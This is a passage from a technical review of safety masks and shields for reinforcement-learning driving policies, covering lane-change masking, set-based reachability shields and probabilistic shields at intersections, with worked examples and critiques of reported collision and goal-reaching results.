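where $j$ is 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise, and $a^*$ is the policy's next choice. A network that learned without the limit may expect to change lanes often, and the predicted total could then exceed two for every lane change it considers. A mask that only checks for collisions might therefore show a smaller effect. The comparison also says little about collisions, because the competing methods had the collision check at selection too.

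Because the method can learn from stored transitions, Kalweit and colleagues also trained it on the highD recordings. A network trained on about 20,000 transitions, including some 5,000 lane changes, performed as well as the simulator-trained network in traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles. Their performance differed more with 50 or more vehicles.

### Impossible, illegal and dangerous maneuvers

Masks remove impossible, illegal and dangerous actions. The system needs only the lane number to rule out impossible actions, such as "change left" from the leftmost lane. It needs a map and the traffic rules to rule out illegal ones, such as exceeding the speed limit or entering a bicycle lane. It treats an action as dangerous if it predicts a collision or an unacceptable risk of one, so it must also predict what other road users will do.

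A mask is a collision shield only if it removes dangerous actions. Masks that just enforce lane and speed rules spare the network from learning the road layout by trial and error, but a car can follow those rules and still hit someone.

*Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses a "rule mask" to reject actions such as changing right from the rightmost lane, and a separate "safety mask" to handle conflicts with other vehicles. Many papers don't make this distinction. Kalweit and colleagues put the edges of the road and the collision check into one set of safety constraints. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) describes a single mask that both limits a truck's exploration to feasible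 actions and prevents unsafe behavior. The truck's policy uses PPO, and the next section describes masking for PPO.

The "unsafe" set for the merging shield in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* includes left turns that will probably cause a collision, which the shield replaces with braking. It also includes two cases that aren't about collisions, which are pointless right turns after the car has merged and failure to merge.

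*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, discusses masks for traffic-light phases and robot obstacle sensors together with collision checks for lane changes, and concludes that masking consistently speeds up learning and enforces safety. Faster learning is plausible for all of these masks, but whether a mask enforces safety depends on what it checks.

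In *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) raised a DQN's success rate with masks that did not check for collisions. They trained the DQN for city streets with two-way traffic and signals, and applied the masks only after training. One mask blocked lane changes while the car was moving slowly in the lane on its route. A stricter one also kept the car out of bicycle lanes and oncoming lanes. Over 100 test episodes, the success rate was 83 percent without a mask, 84.5 percent with the first mask and 90 percent with the stricter one. Success meant reaching the destination in the correct lane without a collision, so some of the gain may come from the car ending up in the wrong lane less often.

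Evaluations of a shield should report its vetoes by type. If most vetoes keep the policy from leaving the road, a high total provides very little evidence of how the shield handles other cars.

### Studies of masked lane changes from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Mukadam and colleagues trained a DQN to change lanes on a freeway, using a technique they called Q-masking. Niu and colleagues compare Q-masking to their own rule mask, which rejects an action that breaks a traffic rule or does not fit the road and selects the action with the next-highest value instead. Kalweit and colleagues class Q-masking among the methods that mask actions only during action selection.

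Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, added formal safety verification. Their DQN received just 13 continuous features and learned to drive as close as possible to a desired speed on simulated highways with any number of lanes. It caused no collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based driver. This is an important early result because the collision check was formal. But Kalweit and colleagues, who include two members of the 2018 team, class this method too as masking only during action selection, so its network could have learned the inflated values described above.

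Wang and colleagues used a simpler check a year later. Their simulator has a three-lane highway loop of 6,946 m and up to 12 other cars. The network takes as input a grid covering 60 m ahead and 30 m behind, and chooses whether to stay in the lane or change left or right. A controller then predicts the paths of the cars in the target lane, assuming they keep their speed and lane. If the predicted distance falls below a threshold at any moment, the controller cancels the lane change and the car stays in its lane. Strictly, this is replacement rather than masking, because the network chooses first and the learning target is unmasked.

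The network trained for 100 laps of about six minutes each. Wang and colleagues then tested each policy ten times:

| Policy | Runs without a collision | Average speed (mph) | Lane changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices with a collision check | 6 of 10 | 44.59 | 152.6 |
| Hand-written rules | 6 of 10 | 45.22 | 8.4 |
| DQN | 2 of 10 | 46.16 | 37.4 |
| DQN with rule-based constraints | 8 of 10 | 46.99 | 8.8 |

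Wang and colleagues added the check to ensure "absolute security", but the car still crashed in two of ten runs. With so few runs, the true share of collision-free laps could be from about 44 to 97 percent, and the lead over the hand-written rules could easily be due to chance.

The larger gap, between eight and two runs, is also hard to interpret. According to the text, all four policies used the same low-level corrector, so the plain DQN should have had the collision check too. But in the table, the random policy changed lanes four times as often as the plain DQN and still crashed less, which suggests that the plain DQN lacked the check. If it did have the check, the check cannot explain the gap.

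Niu and colleagues report better collision figures for a DQN trained to drive an ambulance or similar vehicle at up to 40 m/s through traffic limited to 20 m/s. It had no collisions on a 2 km highway at either of two traffic levels. However, the safety mask relied on SUMO's lane-change checks, which a real car would have to replace with its own sensors and predictions. In the lighter traffic, the vehicle also changed lanes 130 times in 93 seconds, which no one could do on a real highway. The number of lane changes fell to 0.02 once the other vehicles moved out of the way and the reward also took their speed into account.

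Their training shows how the inflated target can persist. When the safety check rejected the network's choice, they left that step out of the training data, but the target still used the maximum value over all actions. A blocked maneuver could therefore raise the target, and no stored experience would lower that maneuver's estimated value.

Recent studies combine the mask with other protections. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses QMIX, a form of Q-learning that trains many vehicles together, to teach automated cars to form platoons among human drivers. The mask blocks a lane change if the time-to-collision with a vehicle in the target lane is below 2.5 seconds. A longitudinal controller keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, a central arbiter stops two automated cars from taking the same gap at once, and the reward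 penalizes collisions and short times-to-collision.

In tests of 100 episodes, the cars had no collisions at any share of automated vehicles, while MOBIL, a standard rule-based lane-change model, had collisions in up to 2 percent of episodes. Two other learning methods in the same framework also had none, so the shared protections probably explain the result, and the mask's own contribution is unknown. Zero collisions in 100 episodes is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent.

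*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) gives a clearer comparison because it tests multi-agent learning with and without a shield. Over 100 simulated evaluation episodes, the unshielded policies averaged 6.3 crashes in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. The shielded policies had no crashes and drove at similar speeds, with a 2.4 percent increase in light traffic.

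Yan and colleagues use their safe-distance rule to select which of the system's DQNs are active, with different networks for keeping the lane and changing it. They chose this design because switching between a learned policy and a different type of controller often causes abrupt movements.

### When neighbors change speed or lane

A collision mask is only as good as its prediction of other road users, and many masks assume that those road users will keep moving as they are. Isele, Cosgun and colleagues (2017) point out that time-to-collision assumes constant speeds and so ignores nearly all information about drivers' intentions. They still used the measure on their own automated vehicle at the time, and considered it relatively reliable and easy to interpret. It remains common in 2026, and *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* applies it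 to both speed adjustments and lane changes, with a minimum time-to-collision of 1 second.

In the following example, a mask that checks time-to-collision allows a lane change that ends in a collision. The ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s, and a change to the left lane would take 4 seconds. A car in that lane is 40 m behind, driving at 30 m/s. At constant speeds, the gap would shrink by 20 m during the maneuver, leaving 20 m. The time-to-collision at the start is 8 seconds, so the mask allows the change.

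But the driver behind sees an open lane and accelerates at 2 m/s². Over the 4 seconds this brings the car 16 m closer than predicted, so when the ego vehicle has finished, the gap is only 4 m and the other car is 13 m/s faster. Even if its driver brakes at 8 m/s² at that instant, the car would close another 10.6 m before matching the ego vehicle's speed, so it hits the ego vehicle unless one of them swerves or the ego vehicle accelerates. The cautious RSS parameters from the previous section would have prevented this, since they require a gap of 120 m at these speeds.

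The assumption that neighboring cars keep their lane can fail even when the target lane is empty. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane of a three-lane highway, another car is level with it in the left lane, and both are about to move into the middle lane. The check by Wang and colleagues considers only cars in the target lane, so it allows the maneuver. A check that included the left lane would also allow it, because it would predict that the other car stays there.

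If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the cars are 1.8 m wide, and each car moves steadily into the middle lane over 4 seconds, their sides touch after about 3 seconds. Repeating the check during the maneuver helps only a little. A system that assigns cars to lanes by their centers would detect the conflict after 2 seconds, when the other car's center enters the middle lane, which is about 1 second before contact.

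In the platooning study, MOBIL's remaining collisions were sideways collisions of this kind. The study's arbiter prevents them between two automated cars, but it has no control over a human driver who heads for the same gap.

A weak prediction also changes what "no safety violations" means. Kalweit and colleagues check safety with a constant-velocity planner, so a policy with no violations has never failed that check, but it could still crash.

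Using more information about each driver can improve the prediction. In *DRNet*, Xu, Chen and Wang (2024) classify surrounding drivers as aggressive, normal or cautious from their recent movements, and combine this classification with a restricted set of safe actions. They argue that a system that treats all drivers alike has to be very conservative to account for the worst of them.

Training can partly correct for a mask that allows too much. When an allowed lane change ends in a simulated crash, the network receives the penalty and lowers the value of that maneuver in similar states. Training cannot correct for a mask that forbids too much, because the car never gets the experience that would show the forbidden maneuvers were safe.

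## Checking a maneuver against every motion other vehicles could make

A shield that predicts other vehicles will keep their speed and lane fails when one of them doesn't. Set-based prediction instead computes every position another vehicle could reach under stated physical limits and traffic rules. If the ego vehicle's planned path never overlaps these positions, no behavior within those limits and rules can cause a collision during the maneuver. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed the main driving shields of this kind. In tests on recorded traffic, these shields eliminated at-fault collisions, but the cars reached their goals less often, especially at intersections.

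### Every position a neighbor could reach

Wang and Althoff build the prediction from three simpler sets. One follows from physics alone. If a car at position $p_0$ with velocity $v_0$ cannot accelerate harder than $a_{\max}$ in any direction, its position after time $t$ satisfies

$$\lVert p(t)-(p_0+v_0t)\rVert\le\tfrac12 a_{\max}t^2 .$$

If another car's acceleration is limited to 11.5 m/s², the positions it could reach by a given time lie within a circle around the point it would reach at constant velocity. The radius is about 6 m after one second and 23 m after two. The software then enlarges this area to account for the car's length and width.

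Physics alone would rule out most driving. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane could touch the next lane within 0.4 seconds at that acceleration, so every car alongside would block the ego vehicle's own lane. Traffic rules make the prediction usable. The lane-following set $O_{\text{lane}}$ contains only positions that the car can reach on permitted lanes without reversing, breaking the speed limit or exceeding its engine power. The set $O_{\text{safe}}$ contains positions too close to the ego vehicle, which certain other drivers must stay out of. The final prediction is

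$$O=(O_{\text{acc}}\cap O_{\text{lane}})\setminus O_{\text{safe}},$$

where $O_{\text{acc}}$ is the set from physics.

With the illegal positions removed, the shield guarantees only legal safety. When another driver breaks one of the rules, Wang and Althoff's software adjusts the limits or stops using the safe-distance set for as long as it detects the violation.

The prediction also covers whole time intervals. A car at 30 m/s travels 12 m in 0.4 seconds, so checking only the start and end of that interval could miss a collision in between.

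Krasowski and colleagues point out that physical limits leave the ego vehicle little room if set too high and can miss what a real car does if set too low. They suggest testing whether recorded movements stay inside the predicted sets. Their highway study assumes braking at up to 11.5 m/s², but their later urban study assumes that no vehicle exceeds 8 m/s². A car at 15 m/s stops in about 14 m at the lower rate and 10 m at the higher one, so a following car that relies on the lower limit could be about 4 m too close.

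### From a maneuver to an entry in the mask

In the highway shield of Krasowski and colleagues, described in the opening section, the planner generates many trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds for each maneuver that keeps the car on the road. They end at speeds from 3.9 m/s below to 7.8 m/s above the desired speed, and up to 2 m to either side of the reference path. The planner discards trajectories that the car could not physically follow and selects the best of the rest with a cost function. The shield then adds the braking stretch, tests for overlap with the predicted positions of other vehicles in every time interval, and enters the result in the mask. Because the cost function selects the trajectory before this test, the shield may reject a lane change that a different trajectory would have made safe.

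### Masking in PPO

PPO picks maneuvers at random according to the policy's probabilities. Krasowski and colleagues implement this by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and taking the maneuver with the highest total, which selects each maneuver with exactly its intended probability. As in a masked DQN, an unsafe maneuver gets a total of minus infinity.

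PPO avoids the inflated learning targets described in the previous section. It estimates the value of a state from the rewards the car collected with the mask running, so the value of a blocked maneuver never enters the target.

The mask can still affect learning through the ratio of new to old probabilities, which PPO keeps close to 1. Masking can change this ratio for the rescaled probabilities that the car uses. Krasowski and colleagues argue that masking leaves the ratio unchanged because the car only takes safe actions, but this is true only of the policy's original probabilities.

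For example, suppose that "change left" is unsafe and an update changes the probabilities as follows:

| Maneuver | Before | After | Before, rescaled | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change left (unsafe) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep lane | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Change right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The original probability of "keep lane" rises by a factor of 1.33, which exceeds PPO's usual limit of 1.2, but the car's actual probability of keeping its lane rises by a factor of only 1.07. An algorithm that uses the original probabilities would therefore limit an update that barely changes the car's behavior. This can slow learning, but it does not allow an unsafe maneuver. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) also warns that accounting for a mask in training without disturbing the learning algorithm is not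 trivial.

### Why the trajectory must end in a safe state

A collision-free trajectory can still lead to a crash after it ends. Suppose a two-second trajectory ends with the ego vehicle traveling at 20 m/s, 10 m behind a stationary queue. The vehicle hits nothing during those two seconds, but it needs 25 m to stop even when it brakes at 8 m/s². Every maneuver then fails the next check, and no fallback controller can prevent the collision.

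In 2018, Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, introduced invariably safe sets to solve this problem. A state is invariably safe if the vehicle can stay free of collisions forever from there. If $F_k$ is the set of collision-free states at time step $k$, Wang and Althoff define the invariably safe set as

$$S_k=\{x_k\in F_k \mid \forall\tau>k,\ \exists u_{[k,\tau]}:\ x_\tau(x_k,u_{[k,\tau]})\in F_\tau\}.$$

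For every later time $\tau$, there must be a sequence of control inputs $u$ that takes the car from $x_k$ to a collision-free state.

Finding the full set takes too much computation to do while driving, so the shield uses a smaller set based on safe distances. The ego vehicle must be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. The required gap is calculated with the shorter safe-distance formula given earlier, using a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The calculation also allows for weaker braking on bends, where the tires must also provide the cornering force. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car at 25 m/s has only about 9.7 m/s² of its 11.5 m/s² left for braking.

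The shield measures this gap from the nearest position the front vehicle could occupy at the end of the maneuver, and uses the lowest speed that vehicle could have by then. Using these worst-case values and using a smaller safe set can both make the shield reject safe maneuvers, but neither makes it accept a dangerous one.

The long-term guarantee follows by induction. The ego vehicle begins in a state from which it has a verified way to stay safe, and it may start a new maneuver only if that maneuver ends in another such state. If no new maneuver passes the next check, the vehicle follows the safe plan it already has. Pek and Althoff's approximation takes time proportional to the number of road users, so a planner can repeat the calculation while driving.

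### Results on German highways

On the highD recordings, the shield eliminated at-fault collisions but lowered the goal-reaching rate (see the table in the opening section). The shielded policies in Krasowski and colleagues' study also caused no collisions during training. In testing, they always kept the safe distance to the car ahead, although the human drivers in the recordings sometimes didn't.

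Krasowski and colleagues say that the shielded car drives more cautiously than people do, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted positions of other vehicles leave little free space. Blocked lane changes can explain at most part of the missed goals, because the recorded drivers changed lanes only about once in ten scenarios, while the feedforward policy's goal-reaching rate fell by 22 percentage points. Small losses of speed may explain some of the rest. The goal was the exact area where the removed car had ended up, and a car that averages 0.5 m/s less over 12 seconds finishes 6 m short, more than a typical car's length. Such a small difference in speed would be hard to see in the paper's nearly identical speed curves.

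Checking every maneuver also made training much slower. An average training step took 0.112 seconds without the shield and 5.46 seconds with it, about 49 times as long. The shielded policies needed one million steps instead of three million, so the total computing time was about 16 times as long.

### Conflict zones at intersections

Keeping a safe distance within one lane is not enough at an intersection, where vehicles approach from different directions. In their urban study, Krasowski and colleagues therefore add a second check based on conflict zones, the areas where the ego vehicle's planned lane crosses a lane another vehicle could use.

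For each vehicle within 50 m, the shield computes the earliest time that vehicle could enter its conflict zone and treats the zone as occupied from then on. The ego vehicle's trajectory, including its fallback maneuver, must not enter the zone after that time. The ego vehicle can cross ahead of another vehicle if it clears the zone soon enough, but it cannot plan to pass close behind, because the check does not predict when the other vehicle will leave.

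The policy chooses from 64 actions. These combine three lane choices (left, keep, right), three directions at the next intersection and seven accelerations from −4 to +4 m/s², which gives 63 regular actions, plus one fallback action. A regular trajectory lasts 0.4 seconds, and the shield adds one of two fallback maneuvers:

- The car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops.
- The car accelerates at 8 m/s² until it has left the intersection, and then brakes to a stop.

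The second option covers a car that is already in the intersection, where stopping would leave it in the path of crossing traffic.

A regular action is allowed only if it passes both checks with the same fallback maneuver. The lane check requires the whole plan to stay at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and, for a lane change, from all vehicles in the target lane. If a lane change becomes unsafe after it begins, the car can abort it, which the earlier highway system did not allow. If no regular action passes, the car carries out the fallback maneuver that it verified with the previous action, and the policy receives a 10-point penalty.

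### Why both checks were necessary

Krasowski and colleagues tested the system on car traffic recorded at three intersections in Aachen, Germany, from the inD dataset. They trained separate policies with both checks, with each check alone and with neither. All the policies, including the baseline, used a mask that removed impossible maneuvers. Each cell gives the goal-reaching rate on the test data, followed by the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision.

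| Safety checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.9% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.0% | 28.8% / 0.0% |
| Lane only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Intersection only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Neither | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |

Only the combination eliminated at-fault collisions. The lane check alone raised the goal-reaching rate by about 10 percentage points at the first two intersections, and collisions fell there too. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a policy learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to choose from. At Heckstraße, however, the lane check alone slightly lowered the goal-reaching rate and raised the collision rate from 1.4 to 2.4 percent. That is a difference of about three collisions in about 290 test scenarios, so it may be due to chance.

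The intersection check alone reduced collisions at Frankenburg but not at the other two sites. A likely reason is that it does not cover the vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane. Its fallback can make the ego vehicle accelerate out of the intersection into a slower car. The lane check covers vehicles in the ego vehicle's own and adjacent lanes but not crossing traffic.

### Why the shielded car rarely reached its goal

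Krasowski and colleagues mainly blame the conservative settings that the guarantee requires. They expect that adding urban traffic rules to the check would help at crowded intersections. They also limited the shield to two fallback maneuvers to keep training fast enough, so the shield rejects actions that would be safe with a different fallback.

In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) attributes most of the loss to the ego vehicle waiting until the intersection is certain to be free because the check does not consider right of way.

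For example, another car may be waiting 5 m before a conflict zone to let the ego vehicle pass. If it accelerated at 8 m/s², it could enter the zone within 1.1 seconds. The ego vehicle is 5 m long and is 10 m from the zone, travelling at 10 m/s. The zone is 4 m long, so the ego vehicle has to travel 19 m to clear it. Even at full acceleration, it would cover only about 16 m in 1.1 seconds. The shield therefore rejects the crossing and the ego vehicle stops, although the other driver has to give way. Each test has a time limit, so the ego vehicle fails to reach its goal if it waits too long.

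The study left out a fourth intersection because the shielded car mostly stopped there. The recordings excluded pedestrians and cyclists, which Krasowski and colleagues say a real system would need to include.

### Attempts to reduce caution and computing time

The urban study needed far less computing time than the highway study. Training a shielded policy for 500,000 steps took about 24 hours, or 0.17 seconds per step, compared with 5.46 seconds per step in the highway study. The comparison is rough because the hardware and tasks differed. One reason for the difference is that the urban shield usually runs a new check only about every 0.4 seconds and continues the verified trajectory in between.

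Another approach is projection, which corrects the policy's trajectory instead of choosing from a list of maneuvers. In Wang and Althoff's version, the policy proposes two seconds of control inputs, and the corrected sequence must avoid all predicted positions of other vehicles and end in an invariably safe state. A slightly unsafe proposal therefore needs only a small correction, while a mask would reject the whole maneuver.

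They first tested this shield on highD with random actions instead of a trained policy. The car never caused a collision, but other vehicles caused collisions in 12 percent of scenarios, and the car reached its goal in only 24 percent. They report that with a trained policy, the shield sped up learning without reducing performance. Their evidence is learning curves that exclude scenarios with no safe plan at the start, and they give no goal-reaching rates to compare with the highway study.

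Wang and Althoff's complete check took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between planning steps, so the tested version was too slow for real-time driving. Predicting other vehicles' positions took 185 milliseconds of that time. They expect the check to run faster if they remove the Python interfaces and run only the C++ code.

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues mentions a 2022 comparison by Wang in which masking a list of maneuvers reached the goal less often than correcting continuous actions. The higher goal-reaching rate came with a weaker safety test, because Wang's shield used a simpler worst-case prediction in which vehicles ahead brake as hard as they can. Wang and Althoff later found that this prediction worked for short plans but caused more crashes and road departures as the planning horizon grew. In one example, it missed another car's lane change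 one second ahead, while set-based prediction included it.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* also corrects continuous actions. Krasowski reports that the method ran in real time on a small F1TENTH test car avoiding static obstacles, but Wang and Althoff note that the method's driving version guarantees safety only until the end of the planned trajectory.

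Raeesi, Khosravi and Sarhadi (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding based Reachable Zonotopes for Autonomous Vehicles*, do much of the computation before the drive. They calculate where the ego vehicle could end up when it follows each type of plan, allowing for tracking errors, and represent these areas as zonotopes, symmetric shapes that a computer can add and compare quickly. Every plan includes a stop. In 500 simulated test episodes, the shielded car had no collisions and always reached its goal. The unshielded policy crashed in 12 percent of episodes and reached its goal in 82 percent. Planning took 0.056 seconds on average.

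These results are much better than those in Aachen, but the task was easier. The other vehicles drove at 20 m/s without changing direction, so the test does not show how the shield would handle a vehicle that suddenly brakes or changes lanes. Raeesi and colleagues reduced the computing time, but the perfect goal-reaching rate may depend on this predictable traffic.

Adding right-of-way rules would address the main cause of the long waits at intersections. Krasowski's dissertation develops shields that follow formal traffic rules, but for ships on the open sea. For cars, *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* noted in 2025 that its authors knew of no earlier benchmark, in a high-fidelity driving simulator, of masks that adapt to the current traffic situation.

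## Probabilistic shields for crossing an intersection without signals

In the Aachen tests, the set-based shield often made the ego vehicle wait even when it had the right of way. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes a similar problem at an intersection in the CARLA simulator, where a worst-case shield guarded against behavior by the other car that often did not occur. A probabilistic shield accounts for how likely such behavior is. It uses a traffic model to calculate each action's chance of ending safely, and blocks the action if that chance is too low. The car can then cross sooner, but each crossing carries a small risk, and these risks can add up over a trip.

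### From a traffic model to a set of allowed actions

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues designed a probabilistic shield for a left turn at an intersection without signals, where the ego vehicle meets another car and a pedestrian. They first presented it at a workshop in 2018, then in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They model the crossing as a Markov decision process whose state contains each road user's position, speed, lane and route. The ego vehicle can brake at 4 or 2 m/s², keep its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s².

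This shield needs the probability of every possible next state, whereas learning needs only a simulator that produces the next state. In the model, the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s with a random variation of up to 1 m/s. The other car yields to a crossing pedestrian, gives way when it turns, and otherwise follows a standard car-following model, with random changes of up to 1 m/s² in its acceleration. If the other car or the pedestrian is absent, it appears at the next step with probability 0.7.

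The safety requirement in temporal logic is

$$\neg\,\text{collision}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{goal},$$

where $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". No collision may happen until the car reaches its goal, 20 m from the intersection.

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a model is to satisfy such a formula. The result depends on what the ego vehicle does later, so Bouton and colleagues compute the highest probability that any policy could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They start with a value of 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, and repeat this update, called value iteration, until the values stop changing:

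$$P^{(k+1)}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}P^{(k)}(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation from the opening section without discounting and with a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The car cannot reach the goal from a collision state, so that state's value stays at 0.

The shield allows every action whose final value $P(s,a)$ exceeds the risk threshold $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{A}_\lambda(s)=\{a \mid P(s,a)>\lambda\}.$$

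If this set is empty, the car takes the action with the highest value, $\pi^*(s)=\arg\max_a P(s,a)$. Its chance of success may still be far below $\lambda$.

For example, suppose the ego vehicle is about to turn and "accelerate" has three possible results. With probability 0.97 the car clears the junction. With probability 0.02 it ends up in a tight state, from which its best chance of success is 0.9. With probability 0.01 it collides. The value of "accelerate" is

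$$0.97\times1+0.02\times0.9+0.01\times0=0.988,$$

so the shield allows it at $\lambda=0.98$ and blocks it at $\lambda=0.99$.

The values rise during the calculation. Until the algorithm computes the tight state's value of 0.9, it counts that state as 0 and gives "accelerate" only 0.97. Stopping early can therefore make this shield too strict, but not too lenient.

### A threshold relative to the safest action

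Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed a similar method independently. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available, so the set of allowed actions is never empty. An action passes if

$$\delta\times\text{risk}(a)\le\text{risk of the safest action},$$

where the risk is the lowest achievable probability of a safety violation after the action.

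With $\delta=0.5$, the shield allows an action with up to twice the risk of the safest one. This works well if the safest action has a risk of 0.1 percent, since the limit is then 0.2 percent. But in a dangerous state where even the safest action has a risk of 40 percent, the shield allows an action with a risk of 80 percent. And if waiting at the stop line has no risk, the shield blocks any action that carries risk, so the car may never enter the intersection.

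In the experiments in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), each test problem had a way to avoid all risk from the start, and the relative shield allowed no risky choices, whatever the value of $\delta$.

### Results for the left turn

Bouton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9999 and divided the state space into a grid, with steps of 2 m for position and 2 m/s for vehicle speed. They then trained a deep Q-network for a million steps, letting it choose only allowed actions. They compared it with a deep Q-network trained without a shield, a hand-written driver similar to the one that controls the other car, and a policy that picks allowed actions at random. They tested each policy in 10,000 simulated runs. The table gives each policy's collision rate and average number of time steps to the goal.

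| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 0.05% / 41.83 | 2.18% / 26.62 | 3.62% / 42.05 |
| Learned, no shield | 0.63% / 22.71 | 0.20% / 14.80 | 0.96% / 22.16 |
| Learned, with shield | 0.00% / 17.24 | 0.00% / 22.44 | 0.00% / 28.47 |
| Random allowed actions | 0.00% / 77.06 | 0.00% / 76.28 | 0.00% / 87.30 |

The random policy is a useful test of the shield, because any safety it has comes from the shield alone. It had no collisions, but took about three times as long as the learned policy with both road users present. The shielded learner also had no collisions during training. (Zero collisions in 10,000 runs still leaves some uncertainty about the true rate, which a later section calculates.)

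The effect on speed varied. The shielded policy needed about 50 percent more steps than the unshielded one with another car and no pedestrian, but 24 percent fewer with only a pedestrian. A likely reason is that the unshielded learner had to weigh speed against a collision penalty, while the shielded one only had to learn to reach the goal quickly. The penalty was hard to tune. With a penalty of 5 points for a collision and a reward of 1 point for reaching the goal, the unshielded car stayed where it was.

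Bouton and colleagues restrict exploration and the final policy to allowed actions, but they do not describe masking the learning target. The network may therefore have learned the inflated values that Kalweit and colleagues warn about. If so, the shielded policy might have been even faster without them.

### How small risks add up

Bouton and colleagues conclude that the trained policy satisfies the safety requirement with the chosen probability. This conclusion does not follow from the shield's rule, because the rule checks one decision at a time.

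Suppose the ego vehicle is edging forward into a busy junction. Each move has a 0.001 chance of a collision, and after each move the car could wait safely until the road is clear. The value of the move is 0.999, so it passes at $\lambda=0.998$. But this value assumes that the car then takes the safe option, and nothing forces the policy to do so. It can edge forward again, and the next move also has a value of 0.999. After 100 such moves, the chance that no collision has happened is

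$$0.999^{100}\approx0.905.$$

The car has a collision risk of 9.5 percent, although the threshold seemed to limit it to 0.2 percent.

The "until goal" part of the requirement can also fail. The shield allows waiting as long as the car could still cross later, so a policy can wait forever without violating the threshold and never reach the goal.

The threshold does limit how fast the risk can grow. After any collision, one can look back to the last action that the policy chose from the allowed set. From then on, the car followed the safest available policy, so the chance of a collision after that action was below $1-\lambda$. Adding this up over $n$ decisions gives

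$$\Pr(\text{collision})\le n(1-\lambda),$$

provided that the car starts in a state with at least one allowed action. For the 100 moves above, the limit is 20 percent. *RECREG* (2026) uses the same argument in a proof, with a separate risk allowance $\epsilon_t$ for each decision, and shows that the risk before step $t$ stays below the sum of the earlier allowances. To keep the total risk over 100 decisions below 0.001, a designer could therefore set each allowance to 0.00001, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.99999$. The price is that fewer crossings would pass.

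The left-turn results suggest that the risk does not always accumulate this way. In the test with one car, the shielded policy took 22.44 steps on average, so its limit for 10,000 runs is about 22 collisions. The limit for the random policy is about 76, but neither policy had any collisions. Most allowed actions were probably much safer than the threshold required, perhaps because the other car was programmed to give way and keep its distance.

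### Shields that limit the risk of a whole trip

One solution is to include the remaining risk in the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this and guarantees a minimum probability of avoiding unsafe states over a whole run, both during and after training. The method requires knowledge of the transition probabilities that affect safety.

In the edging example, suppose the car may have a total risk of 0.01. A move with risk $r$ uses up part of the current budget $b$, and if no collision happens, the car continues with

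$$b'=\frac{b-r}{1-r}.$$

After the first move, the budget falls from 0.01 to about 0.009. After ten moves, almost nothing is left, and the car must wait until it can proceed without risk. The shield now treats the same traffic situation differently depending on the risks the car has already taken.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) applies the budget idea without a traffic model. A neural network learns to estimate the future safety cost of each action, and the shield mixes the policy's choice with the safest known action until the expected cost is within the budget. This limits the average cost over many runs, but the limit is looser when the network's estimates are less accurate.

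Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged, even with a perfect model and a full record of the trip.

For example, suppose the ego vehicle meets light traffic on half its trips and heavy traffic on the other half, and its overall collision risk per trip must not exceed 0.001. In either case, it can wait at no risk or take a gap with a collision risk of 0.002. A policy that takes the gap only in light traffic, or only in heavy traffic, has an overall risk of $0.5\times0.002=0.001$, which is within the limit. A policy that takes the gap in both cases has a risk of 0.002, which exceeds it.

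On any one trip, the shield observes only one kind of traffic and has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the gap in both cases, it lets the unsafe policy through, but if it blocks the gap in either, it interferes with a safe policy.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises:

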